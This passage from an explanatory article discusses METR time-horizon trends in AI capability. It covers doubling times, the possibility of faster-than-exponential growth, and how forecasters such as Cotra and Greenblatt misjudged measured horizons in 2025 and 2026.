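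Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times in their own work, close to the tenfold figure, though people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra calls that figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour mattered more, a smaller speed-up would be enough.

"AI has sped up research" can mean that one task gets done 1.8 times as fast, that models improve twice as fast, or that a researcher's labour produces ten times as much. None of these figures is derived from a time horizon, and no single conversion factor could produce all three. A report that gives a speed-up should state what got faster and compared with what.

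### Faster-than-exponential growth

There is a good argument that the doubling time cannot stay constant. An AI that could do anything a person can do would have an infinite time horizon, because there would be no task length at which it usually failed. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so reaching that level would require the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point. Kwa accepts the argument but says there is little data on how strong the effect will be.

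The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, includes the effect in its forecasting model as a "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. According to Kwa, changing this one factor can move the forecast arrival of the first "automated coder", an AI that could take over an AI company's programming, from 2028 to 2050.

The forecast date depends heavily on whether doubling times change. In this simplified example, the next doubling takes four months. If every later one also takes four months, ten doublings take 40 months and raise the horizon from one working week to about 20 years of human work. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, the ten take 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each is 10% longer, the ten take 64 months.

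The measurements so far are hardly enough to distinguish these cases. After three doublings, the three curves are only about a month apart, while a twofold error in a single horizon corresponds to four months. A forecast that gives one date therefore depends on an assumed value for this factor, which a reader should check before considering the date.

### Dismissing the trend

The chart is still worth consulting despite these corrections, because ignoring it has also led people to poor forecasts. Even Ajeya Cotra, who takes the trend seriously, underestimated it. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours.

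The leading model then was Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. By the end of 2026, that horizon would reach about 17 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 46 if it doubled every four. Cotra knew progress might have sped up, and so raised the estimate somewhat, but stayed much closer to the slower rate. In February METR measured Opus 4.6, and the corrected estimate was about 12 hours. Within weeks, more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected in a year had happened.

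Cotra responded in March with a new guess of over 100 hours by the end of the year, and predicted that METR might struggle to build tasks that could measure a horizon that long. Within two months, METR ran short of hard tasks. The longest horizon it has published since is one working week, for GPT-6 Astra, which is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. However, METR has not measured every new model, and its new suite may not match the old one. One surprising model can lead a forecaster to overcorrect, especially when the confidence interval for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours.

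Greenblatt had the reverse experience in 2025. There had been reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by that August, as developers put much more computing power into reinforcement learning. GPT-5's measured horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, without very large jumps.

A sceptic can still make a good case for a slowdown by giving a reason and a date. *METR Time Horizons* attributes some of the recent speed to that same growth in reinforcement learning, and predicts that the pace will fall in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute spending and can no longer grow so quickly. METR's 3.6-month doubling time shows no slowdown yet, but a rate fitted to many models is slow to reflect a change. If horizons doubled only once between late 2026 and mid-2027,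 that would be evidence for the sceptics, because the November rate implies about two doublings.
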